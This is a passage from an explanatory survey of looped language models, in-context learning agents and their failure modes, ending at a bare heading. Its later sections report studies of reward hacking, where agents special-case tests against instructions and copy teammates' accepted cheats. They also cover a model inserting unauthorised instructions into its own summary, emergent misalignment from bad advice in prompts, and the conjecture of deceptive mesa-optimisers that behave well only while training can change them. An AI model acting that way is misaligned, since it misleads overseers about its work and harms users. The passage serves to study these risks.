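for every loop before the last, where the model has to stop. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, this chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A user who sets the threshold at 0.5 gets the answer after two loops, and a higher threshold allows more.

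Without a correction, training would push the gate towards always using the last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate assigns more probability to them, they receive more of the training signal, and they improve further. Zhu and colleagues countered this with a term that rewards spreading the probability over all the loops. They then trained the gate separately to continue only when another loop would noticeably lower the loss.

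### Fewer weights, but not less computation

Looped models compare most favourably with models that have the same number of weights, but that comparison ignores the extra computation looping requires. Geiping and colleagues trained an otherwise identical version of Huginn that passed through the loop only once. After both models had trained on the same 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 10.2% of a set of school maths problems and the single-pass version solved 2.2%. However, Huginn with 32 loops applied more than 16 times as many layers to each token.

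A rougher comparison accounts for training computation. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took nearly as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. If training computation is proportional to weights times tokens, Huginn used about 1.5 times as much as OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights and 2.5 trillion training tokens. The two did about equally well on most general tests. Huginn was much better at maths, but its training text was unusually rich in maths and code.

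The next table compares Ouro with two ordinary models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. Multiplying the number of weights by the number of loops gives a rough measure of the computation per token.

| Model | Weights | Weights × loops | Training tokens | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 1.4 billion | 5.6 billion | 7.7 trillion | 67.4% | 48.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 73.2% | 51.4% | 59.6% |
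| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6 billion | 10.4 billion | 7.7 trillion | 74.6% | 55.7% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 76.6% | 53.7% | 62.3% |

Ouro gets general scores similar to those of larger models with about a third of the weights, but with all four loops it does more computation per token than they do. Its lead on the maths test MATH500 is hard to attribute to the loops, because the later stages of its training included a lot of maths and worked solutions. After further training on reasoning examples, the larger Ouro model scored 64.7% on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, while Qwen3-8B scored 73.0%.

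Zhu and colleagues' controlled experiments are more informative about what loops do. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of factual knowledge per weight, but the looped ones were much better at combining facts. Similarly, *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* found that accuracy on simple reasoning tasks rose with the logarithm of depth, and rose 1.19 times as fast when the depth came from loops rather than new layers. A looped model can still be less accurate than an ordinary one of the same depth, because 1.19 is a ratio of rates of improvement, not of accuracies.

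### Too many loops

More loops can also make a model worse. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the benefit of added loops as unreliable, especially in the Ouro models.

A loop can work at one length and fail at another. Suppose each pass halves most of the error in the state but multiplies one small part of it by 1.1. If that part starts at 0.01, it is only about 0.015 after four loops, too small to matter in training. After 32 loops it is 0.21, and after 64 it is 4.5. Training that always uses four loops would do little to remove such an error. Huginn trained with a random and often large number of loops, which probably helps explain why its scores kept rising up to 32 loops.

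*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists several recent attempts to solve this problem, including training that stops at random depths and training that limits how far the state drifts. Other 2026 designs repeat only a middle block of layers, or convert an existing language model into a looped one instead of training one from scratch.

Loops also take time and memory. Each loop has to wait for the one before, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that a standard implementation stores separate keys and values for every loop. A model with 24 layers and four loops therefore needs as much storage for keys and values as one with 96 layers. Geiping and colleagues reduced this storage by letting later loops overwrite the entries of earlier ones. Huginn did no worse on a test of conversation when it had room for only four loops' entries.

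*Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) combines looped layers with a separate store of knowledge. The layers repeatedly retrieve information from this store and refine their state, then produce several tokens at once.

The design in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) is still only a proposal. The model would pass the final state of its 48 decoder layers from each token to the next. This would combine repeated layers with recurrence along the text, so after 1,000 tokens the longest path of computation would run through 48,000 layers. However, those layers would have to process the text one token at a time, even during training. Zhang writes that gains in reasoning and efficiency "remain to be established".

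### Reasoning without words

A language model can also get more computation by writing out its reasoning, since each token it writes goes back through the network. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested whether Huginn's loops let it reason step by step internally. The researchers translated Huginn's intermediate states into words while it did arithmetic and found little evidence of ordered steps, although they couldn't rule them out. Huginn also solved far more school maths problems when it wrote its steps down.

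Looped models are harder to oversee than models that reason in writing, which anyone can read even if it is sometimes misleading. Huginn's state is a list of 5,280 numbers per token, and researchers can use a probe to find only what they already know to look for. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues argue that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on people's ability to audit systems before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards.

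## Large agents trained to adapt across repeated attempts

The recurrent agents of 2016 learned to play slot machines and navigate small mazes, but each network handled only one family of tasks. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) was the first attempt to apply this approach on a very large scale, with one agent that could adapt to a huge range of unfamiliar problems. Hoppmann and Scholz place it at the end of a line of memory-based learners that began with RL².

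### Worlds with hidden rules

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds. Each task has a landscape, coloured objects, a goal and a set of rules. A rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come close together. If the goal is to hold a purple cube and the world doesn't contain one, the agent has to make it. Other rules destroy objects the agent needs. The program can hide the rules, so the agent has to discover them by experiment.

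XLand 2.0 allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks, and the training pool contained 25 billion of them. The agent had one to six attempts at each task and kept its memory between attempts. Each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world returned to its starting arrangement.

That memory was a six-layer transformer in which each layer could look back over 300 stored steps. What a layer stores already reflects the steps before it, so in theory the six layers together reach back 1,800 steps, enough for six of the longest attempts. A GRU of the same total size adapted poorly, but it recovered most of the transformer's performance when it could use attention to look up its own past states.

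Most randomly chosen tasks were too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from, so the researchers kept an archive of the tasks on which its predictions of future reward were least accurate. If the agent predicts a total future reward of 10 and a step later, having received nothing, predicts only 6, the error is about 4. The researchers counted only errors in the last attempt, because errors in earlier attempts are a normal part of exploring. The tasks in the archive became more complex as the agent improved, although nobody had programmed this increase.

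Large networks also needed a smaller, already trained agent as a teacher. For the first four billion steps, AdA learned partly by matching this agent's action probabilities, a method called distillation. A transformer with 265 million weights did worse than one with 23 million when trained without a teacher, but clearly better when the smaller one was its teacher.

### What AdA gained from each attempt

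The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks, giving it 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 attempts and scoring only the last one. More attempts improved the score on over 80% of the tasks. The second attempt brought the largest gain, but scores were still rising at 13 attempts, more than twice the number used in training. AdA's scores stopped rising after that, but another agent, trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory, kept adapting for more than half an hour.

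In one task, AdA had to make a black cube by bringing the right pair of objects together, while the wrong pair would disappear. In its first attempts, it tried different combinations. Once it found the right one, it took shorter routes to collect those objects. With eight attempts, it did almost as well as an agent that had been trained further on the test tasks.

AdA did equally well on its first attempt whether it had one attempt or eight, even though it received the number of attempts as an input. Unlike the agent with the informative slot machine, it showed no sign of giving up early reward for information. Bauer and colleagues couldn't tell whether AdA had failed to learn this strategy or whether the strategy is rarely useful in XLand. When a task gives no reward until the agent finds the solution, an agent with one attempt has as much reason to experiment as an agent with eight.

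For comparison, 100 people played 30 hand-designed tasks after practising on 23 others. Both the people and AdA improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply. This compares only how fast they adapt. AdA had far more experience, having trained for 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play at its 7.5 steps per second. The human players also reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

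AdA could also learn from demonstrations. When a better-trained agent controlled AdA's body for the first attempt, AdA did better on later attempts, although its training had included no demonstrations. This worked best for short routes and solutions with one or two rules. With three or more rules, AdA tended to remember only some of them.

### Imitating a learner instead of an expert

AdA had to practise in its worlds throughout training, whereas Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer from recordings. They ran an ordinary RL algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded everything it did as it learned. They then trained the transformer, using log loss, to predict each recorded action from the history before it. Because the recorded behaviour improves over time, predicting it well requires the transformer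 to produce actions slightly better than those in its context. On a new task, the transformer's own actions fill the context, and it keeps improving on them with its weights frozen.

In one test, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a dark room of 9 × 9 squares. Training covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions. The transformer learned new combinations almost perfectly. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour mostly failed to explore, because the expert recordings contained no searching to imitate.

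The transformer also learned in fewer steps than the algorithm it had imitated. That algorithm pooled the experience of 100 copies of the agent, but each recording followed only one copy, so the improvement in a recording looked faster than it was. Keeping only every tenth attempt from a single agent's recording had a similar effect.

### When imitation becomes learning

Laskin and colleagues found that the transformer needed a context long enough to hold two to four attempts for near-optimal learning. With a shorter context, it can't compare attempts, so it can't continue the improvement from one to the next. *XLand-100B* (2024), which introduces a dataset for this kind of training, also calls it essential that the context hold several attempts, ordered by increasing reward.

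According to *Vintix* (2025), earlier work showed that researchers can approximate the learning history of a real algorithm by adding noise to a good agent's actions, and that transformers trained on these artificial histories also learn in context. This greatly reduces the training needed to produce the data, since the original method can require thousands of training runs, according to *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024). The same paper notes that in-context learning can fade as training continues, as it does in small transformers that memorise their tasks.

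Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, give a Bayesian account of what the transformer learns. Like the ideal forecaster for coins, the ideal imitator averages over the possible tasks, weighting each by its probability given the history. In their reading, the transformer infers the task and then acts as the source algorithm would on it, but inferring the task is often unnecessary. An algorithm such as UCB, which gives rarely tried slot machines a bonus, uses only the history to choose. If the transformer has the same history, UCB's choice is the same for every possible task, so averaging over tasks changes nothing. The transformer needs to infer the task only when part of the history is missing, for example because other copies of the agent collected it.

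This would explain a result from Laskin and colleagues' slot machine experiments. The best-paying arms were nearly always odd-numbered in training and nearly always even-numbered in the test. The transformer trained to imitate UCB did almost as well as UCB itself, while RL² did much worse. Training on reward had encouraged RL² to favour odd arms, but UCB has no such preference, so imitating it would not teach one.

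*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) notes that transformers trained to imitate a reinforcement learning algorithm tend to copy its inefficient behaviour too, and proposes that they also learn how the environment works and use that knowledge to plan. A survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), adds that if the recorded tasks never change, a transformer may learn to keep relying on actions that used to succeed after they have stopped working.

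When tasks are long, several attempts may also not fit in the context. Ma and colleagues tested this with 50 pulls on a set of slot machines, 50 steps without reward, and then 50 more pulls on the same machines. A transformer with a short context forgot the first 50 pulls and had to explore again. They solved this by adding recurrence. When the context fills up, a second transformer compresses it into a short list of vectors, and a gate mixes these into a long-term memory. This is much like how a GRU updates its state, but it happens once per block of experience instead of at every step. The agent trained only with 50-step interruptions, but it matched UCB with interruptions of 100 and 200 steps. A transformer with a context long enough for the whole training sequence got much worse at those lengths.

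### Language agents that learn from failed attempts

A language model can keep written notes on its attempts. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, to do this. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at the same problem. After a failure, the model writes down what went wrong and a new plan, then reads these notes on the next attempt.

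Training credits each action with later rewards in the same attempt and discounted rewards from later attempts. With the usual discount factor of 0.6 and a reward of 10 for success, a failed first attempt receives about 6 if the second succeeds and 3.6 if only the third does, whereas ordinary RL would give it nothing. The reflections receive credit in the same way, so the model learns to write useful ones.

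The tasks included Sokoban with two boxes, Minesweeper with three mines, and Webshop, where the agent searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a description. The table shows the percentage of problems solved within one and three attempts. Reflexion prompts an untrained model to write reflections. GiGPO is the strongest ordinary RL method in the comparison. LaMer uses the same algorithm, so the main difference between them is that LaMer assigns credit across attempts.

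| Method | Sokoban, 1 | Sokoban, 3 | Minesweeper, 1 | Minesweeper, 3 | Webshop, 1 | Webshop, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 6.8 | 12.9 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Reflexion | 6.4 | 12.1 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| GiGPO | 41.6 | 44.1 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 | 55.9 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

Reflection did little for the untrained model, so the ability to benefit from it came from training. On Minesweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt and much better by the third. We would expect this from an agent that gives up some early success to gain information, which AdA did not seem to do. But LaMer also practised fewer first attempts than GiGPO, eight per problem instead of 24, which may explain some of the difference.

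Second attempts are also especially easy to improve in Minesweeper, because the board stays the same and an agent that has hit a mine knows where that mine is.

The agents did best when they kept only their reflections and discarded the record of earlier attempts. On Minesweeper, they solved 80.5% of boards this way, compared with 74.4% when they kept both and 69.5% with the record alone. Jiang and colleagues suspect that reflections give more focused guidance. Training with the method took about twice as long, because the attempts have to run one after another.

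### Language models that edit their own context

On tasks that last for hours, even a language model's context fills up. Most systems deal with this through a fixed procedure, such as summarising everything once the text reaches a certain length. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, let the model decide. They store its context as a file, which the model can edit with ordinary computer commands, and any change takes effect at the next turn. If $c_t$ is the context at turn $t$, a standard model can only add to it, while a context language model calculates

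$$c_{t+1} = f(c_t)$$

This has the same structure as a recurrent network, with text as the state. The model selects what to keep, as an LSTM's gates do, but it can also reorganise what it keeps. In one run, a model coordinating several others maintained a scoreboard of their progress, edited it 163 times, and kept its whole context between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens.

Existing models could do this without further training. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.6-27B answered 59.4% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long research tasks, compared with about 53% for the best fixed method, and used about a fifth less computation. In a 24-hour test, six agents worked together to speed up a set of connected programs, and editable contexts led to a 65% greater improvement than automatic summaries at the same cost.

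Shao and colleagues used RL to train a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, to edit its own context. Before training, its accuracy was 28.8%, compared with 34.7% when a fixed method summarised the context instead. The training rewarded correct answers, with larger rewards for those that took less computation. It didn't reward editing itself, because the model could then have earned rewards by deleting useful information. Training raised accuracy to 42.5% with editing and 42.1% with summarising, so the two were almost equally accurate, but the editing model used 39% less computation.

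An editable context also lets mistakes and malicious instructions persist. Shao and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of a model that inserted unauthorised instructions into its own summary, which affected its later behaviour.

### A learned rule for changing weights

All these agents adapt through their state or context. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind, *Nature*, 2025) instead uses meta-learning to find a rule for changing an agent's weights. One network plays a game, choosing actions and making predictions. A second network processes a stretch of the first one's experience and calculates targets for those actions and predictions. The first network then changes its weights to move closer to the targets. The outer loop adjusts the second network so that agents trained with its targets earn more reward.

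Training found the learning rule itself, unlike in MAML. Nobody specified what the agent's extra predictions should mean, so the rule could make them mean whatever proved useful.

The researchers discovered one version of the rule on 57 Atari games, where it outperformed the existing hand-designed rules. They then froze it and used it to train new agents on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in the discovery. There it outperformed established methods, including MuZero, an earlier DeepMind algorithm that plans ahead. The rule works with an agent's outputs and not directly with its images, which helps it transfer to games that look different and have different controls.

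The discovered learning rule transfers more broadly than AdA does, but learning with it is much slower. An agent that uses the rule starts each new game with untrained weights and needs millions of steps. AdA adapts within minutes, but only in worlds built from the same objects and kinds of rule as those it trained in.

### What a wider range of tasks bought

AdA agents trained on 25 billion tasks did better on new ones than agents trained on 200 million, and the larger of two networks gained more. The variety of tasks also mattered. In one experiment, the researchers replaced 4,000 different landscapes with a single empty room and 5,000 starting arrangements of the objects. Transformers trained in the empty room did worse as they grew beyond 42 million weights, while those trained in the varied landscapes kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size tested. The two groups had different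 teachers, so the landscapes may not explain the whole difference.

Extra size and memory helped AdA most when it had many attempts and on the tasks that were hardest for it. But larger networks need more computation to run. At equal total computation, the transformer with about 57 million weights performed best, ahead of the one with 265 million.

The discovered rule also benefited from a wider variety of environments. When the researchers developed a second version on 103 environments instead of 57, it did about as well on Atari and better on other tests.

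LaMer was trained on far fewer kinds of task, and its transfer was correspondingly modest. On harder Sokoban levels with more boxes, both LaMer and ordinary RL did worse, but LaMer kept a lead of about ten percentage points. In a text-based simulation of housework, Jiang and colleagues trained agents to find, clean, heat and examine objects, then tested them on two unfamiliar chores. LaMer succeeded at cooling an object 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL, and at moving two objects 50.2% of the time, compared with 36.0%. Cooling an object closely resembles heating one, so these results show that LaMer can adapt to similar tasks, but not that it could handle a very different one.

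AdA's failures show the limit more clearly. In one hand-designed task, it had to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either object destroyed it. The solution was to push them with a third object. Human players managed this, but AdA never did. Using one object to move another is extremely rare in XLand. AdA also failed a task in which it had to turn an object into something safe to carry and then change it back. Extra attempts didn't help with either task, nor did further training on the test tasks or a demonstration by a human expert.

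## Systems that adapt to the wrong goal or habit

AdA failed its hardest tasks because it never found a solution, however many attempts it had. A system can also fail while adapting skilfully. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish two cases. In capability misgeneralisation, a system loses its skill in an unfamiliar situation, as when a transformer trained on a narrow range of linear functions is tested on a different range. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skill but uses it for something its designers did not intend. Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean only a task that the behaviour accomplishes well, without assuming that anything inside the system represents it.

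An agent might plan using a model of how the world works and a biased estimate of what earns reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving this agent's model of the world would help it pursue the wrong target more competently.

### An agent that follows the wrong leader

The clearest example is an agent that DeepMind trained to learn from others. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) placed the agent in simulated landscapes with obstacles and several coloured spheres. It gains a point for each sphere it enters in the right order and loses one for each it enters out of order. The right order changes each episode, and the agent may go round the spheres in either direction. With five spheres, a random order is right one time in twelve.

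The agent trained alongside a scripted bot that knew the order. The bot disappeared from time to time, so the agent also had to remember the route. The agent used an LSTM for memory and received its past rewards as an input, as in RL². After training, it could learn a new route with its weights fixed. In 1,000 tests, every correct cycle it completed went in the direction the bot had shown.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the bot with one that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles, losing points, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent repeated a wrong route after the bot had gone.

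When Shah and colleagues instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of skill did less damage, because an agent that does nothing usually scores about zero.

### Why the penalties made no difference

In training, the bot was almost always right, so following the bot and visiting the spheres in the right order led to the same actions and rewards. After the bot disappeared, repeating its route and keeping to the right order also led to the same actions and rewards. Training changes the weights according to the rewards, so it could not select one goal over the other.

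The penalties could have alerted the agent to a bad partner, but it had never needed to learn that connection. Suppose that copying a reliable bot leads to a penalty at 5% of spheres, because of the agent's own slips, while copying an unreliable one always does. If one training bot in ten was unreliable, a single penalty gives odds of

$$\frac{0.1\times 1}{0.9\times 0.05}\approx 2.2$$

that the current bot is unreliable, or a probability of 69%. A second penalty raises it to 98%. But if all the training bots were reliable, the probability starts at zero and no number of penalties can raise it. The two-coin learner has the same problem with a coin of bias 0.6.

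Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a variety of partners, including noisy ones and ones with different aims, but they did not test this. Another of their experiments shows that the agent's dependence on its partner was not inevitable. In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent learned with continued training to find the order by trial and error, and it stopped needing its partner. When the worlds became larger as the agent improved, it kept relying on its partner.

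Shah and colleagues tested more varied training in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on this version ran to the end and usually ignored a coin placed in the middle. It scored about the same when the coin was invisible, so it wasn't heading for the coin. When they varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each training level, the agent learned to collect it anywhere.

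An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training contains enough information to tell the two goals apart. In another game, apples earned points and shields protected the agent from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them. In longer tests, they kept collecting too many shields after destroying the monsters, although shields had never earned them points. Training on 100-step episodes solved this, because the agents then experienced a world without monsters.

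Designers may not know in advance which features to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore uses an automatic opponent to find training environments with high regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. If an agent runs past a coin worth 10 points, its regret is 10, so the opponent will favour similar levels. Training on these environments reduced goal misgeneralisation. Choosing the environments with the lowest reward is less reliable, because it can select levels where no agent could earn much.

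The same ambiguity can arise from examples in a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $x + y - 3$ after asking for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns, so the examples fitted both "ask for missing values" and "ask a question before answering". Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when the user entered 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

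### A learned procedure with its own objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made a more ambitious argument, about what happens inside a network. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented within the system. Training is an optimiser, and it might produce a network that is also an optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser.

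They use a simple model to explain why this might happen. Suppose training can apply a total of $P$ bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of remaining strategies. It costs $f(x)$ bits to produce a network that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself on each task. Training has to divide the remaining bits among $N$ kinds of task, so the total optimisation for each task is

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

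If $P$ is 1,000 and $f(x) = x^2$, the best value of $x$ is $N/2$, which is 5 bits for ten kinds of task and 20 bits for forty. More varied tasks therefore favour networks that run their own search. Hubinger and colleagues also expect memory to favour such networks, since a recurrent network can store intermediate results.

Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, so the network can end up with any objective that produces good outputs in training. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks red things will do as well as one that seeks doors. If the doors are later blue and the mazes contain other red objects, the agent that seeks red things will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues expect many objectives besides the one the designers intended to fit the training data.

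In the most worrying case, the network has an objective other than the intended one but learns what training rewards, and it behaves as its designers want while training can still change it. Behavioural tests might not reveal its actual objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this analysis speculative, and wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. They named RL² and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* as the existing work closest to producing mesa-optimisers.

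### How much of the argument has evidence behind it

There is good evidence that networks can learn internal procedures during training. A layer of linear attention learned to perform a step of gradient descent, and the Sokoban agent forms plans that researchers have read and changed.

The evidence for separate objectives is much weaker. The attention layer's procedure reduces the same kind of error that its training reduces. The Sokoban agent comes closer to a mismatch because it ignores length when it compares routes, but it still usually takes the shorter route.

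The partner-following agent clearly pursued something unintended, but nobody has found a representation of an objective inside it. Bhoopchand and colleagues found units in its memory that tracked whether the partner was present, and one that was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of the reward it received there. The agent could use this information to follow its partner, but finding these units doesn't show that it searches for actions that serve a goal.

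There is also a general objection to treating in-context learners as mesa-optimisers. When a task has hidden features, any good strategy must depend on past observations, so training for reward will produce a strategy that appears to learn, whether or not it uses search. For example, a simple counting rule is ideal for two slot machines whose payout probabilities add up to 1. The rule adapts to every new pair of machines without comparing plans or representing an objective.

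Hubinger and colleagues' definition supports this objection. They point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimising for anything, so RL²'s ability to adapt is weak evidence that it contains a mesa-optimiser. Goal misgeneralisation can still be harmful, though, because an agent following a simple rule such as "go where the partner goes" can lose as many points as one following a deliberate plan.

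Deceptive behaviour during training is still conjecture for all these networks. Their inputs are numbers, game boards and simulated landscapes, which give them no obvious way to detect that they are being trained.

### Bad advice in the prompt

Language models can pick up bad habits from a prompt as well as from training. In emergent misalignment, a model learns bad behaviour on one narrow subject and then behaves badly on others. Researchers first found this in models whose weights they had changed by further training. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt could have the same effect. They attributed the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling models to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

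Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether the harmful text alone was responsible. They put eight pieces of bad advice about finance or extreme sports into prompts for Gemini 3.1 Pro, presenting the same words either as an assistant's answers to earlier questions or as extracts from documents. They then asked the model 64 general questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

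Across ten sets of examples for each subject, presenting the advice as an assistant's answers raised the share of misaligned answers by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. The share stayed below 1% when the advice appeared in documents. The table gives the results for the 35 questions unrelated to finance, physical risk, medicine or similar subjects.

| Subject of the bad advice | Presented as an assistant's answers | Presented as documents |
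|---|---|---|
| Finance | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports | 31.4% | 1.4% |

One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. After the assistant-style examples, Gemini recommended cutting off existing social support. After the documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people. Human raters found the same gap without knowing which prompt had produced each answer.

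Further controls showed that the effect occurs only with both bad content and a cue to continue it. When Gemini was asked to continue in the manner of the text, 54.3% of its answers were misaligned after harmful text on either subject, compared with none after safe text of the same length. Labelling the bad advice as examples of what not to do also prevented the effect.

In-context learning does not produce this effect in every model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Several smaller open models had no consistent gap even with 128 examples, mostly because they refused or became incoherent. Grok's answers also depended on where the text appeared to come from. With a cue to continue, 35.2% were misaligned when the financial advice appeared as Grok's own earlier replies, but less than 2% were when it appeared as the output of a software tool.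 Gemini followed the advice in both cases.

Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy, a system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence. A system message is an instruction from the developer that takes priority over the rest of the prompt. In four tests of 105 answers each, adding the message reduced the share of misaligned answers from between 40.0% and 56.2% to zero. The researchers did not test the message against prompts designed to get around it, and they don't regard it as a general defence.

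### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that work in teams also read each other's work, which can contain bad examples. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each counted once per round. An agent had to write a program and could check it with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents to report a task they couldn't complete and forbade code that gave special answers for particular tests.

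Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier programs, which were labelled "accepted" if they had passed the visible tests. 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Other OpenAI models also cheated more often after seeing a single accepted cheat. With GPT-4.1, 86% of agents cheated after seeing one, compared with 9% otherwise. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that Claude models in general resist such examples. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

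The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem, but mainly within one conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32% if their first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% versus 32%. The weights did not change, so the habit depended on the context, much as old examples in a prompt can interfere with a new task.

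Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On one programming problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

The strength of this effect is harder to judge outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. They probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

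### Permission, copying or a change of character

An agent can learn from an accepted cheat both that cheating seems to be allowed and how to do it. Vaid's experiments partly separate these two kinds of information. The table combines results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
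| A statement that programs passing the visible tests are accepted | 44% |
| A working cheat from an unnamed source | 20% |
| A teammate's cheat, without a label or the statement | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected" by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 96% |

Copying can't fully explain the cheating, because the statement about acceptance increased it without showing agents a method. Permission can't fully explain it either, because a third of agents cheated after a reviewer had rejected the example. The agents that cheated wrote their own code, so they could have copied only the idea.

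Vaid also looked for signs of permission inside Llama 3.1. A probe gave a score of 0 when the model worked alone and 1 when the instructions allowed cheating. It gave 0.49 for an accepted cheat and 0.35 for an unlabelled one. The uncertainty ranges overlap considerably, so this result only weakly supports the permission explanation.

A third possibility is that bad examples change the character a model adopts. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models after further training on harmful data. The training strengthened internal features related to deception, sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening single features in normal models caused up to 62% of their answers to be misaligned, and adjusting features in misaligned models almost restored normal behavior. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*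 (2026) proposes that such training can also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart. Both studies concern models with changed weights, so they don't show that bad examples in a prompt have the same effect.

A model could use the same calculation to work out what a prompt is asking for and to adopt a character. Suppose one adviser in a hundred is reckless, and that reckless advisers give reckless answers 90% of the time, while careful advisers do so 5% of the time. Each reckless answer in the prompt then multiplies the odds that the adviser is reckless by 18. Two such answers raise the probability from 1% to 77%, and three raise it to 98%. A model that continued as this adviser would be reckless on other subjects too. Extracts from documents would have little effect, because they are not evidence about who is answering.

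Experiments could distinguish the three explanations because each predicts different behavior. If agents have only inferred that cheating is acceptable on this task, their answers to unrelated questions should stay normal. If they have copied a method, they should stop cheating when it no longer works. If their character has changed, their answers to unrelated questions should get worse, and suppressing the features that Vetter and colleagues identified should reverse the change. Vaid tested whether the cheating carried over on just one other programming problem, which had the same kind of flaw, so the result fits all three explanations. Liu and colleagues' results on unrelated questions count against simple copying, but they report that their attempt to control the effect through a model's internal activity failed.

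### Warnings and audits

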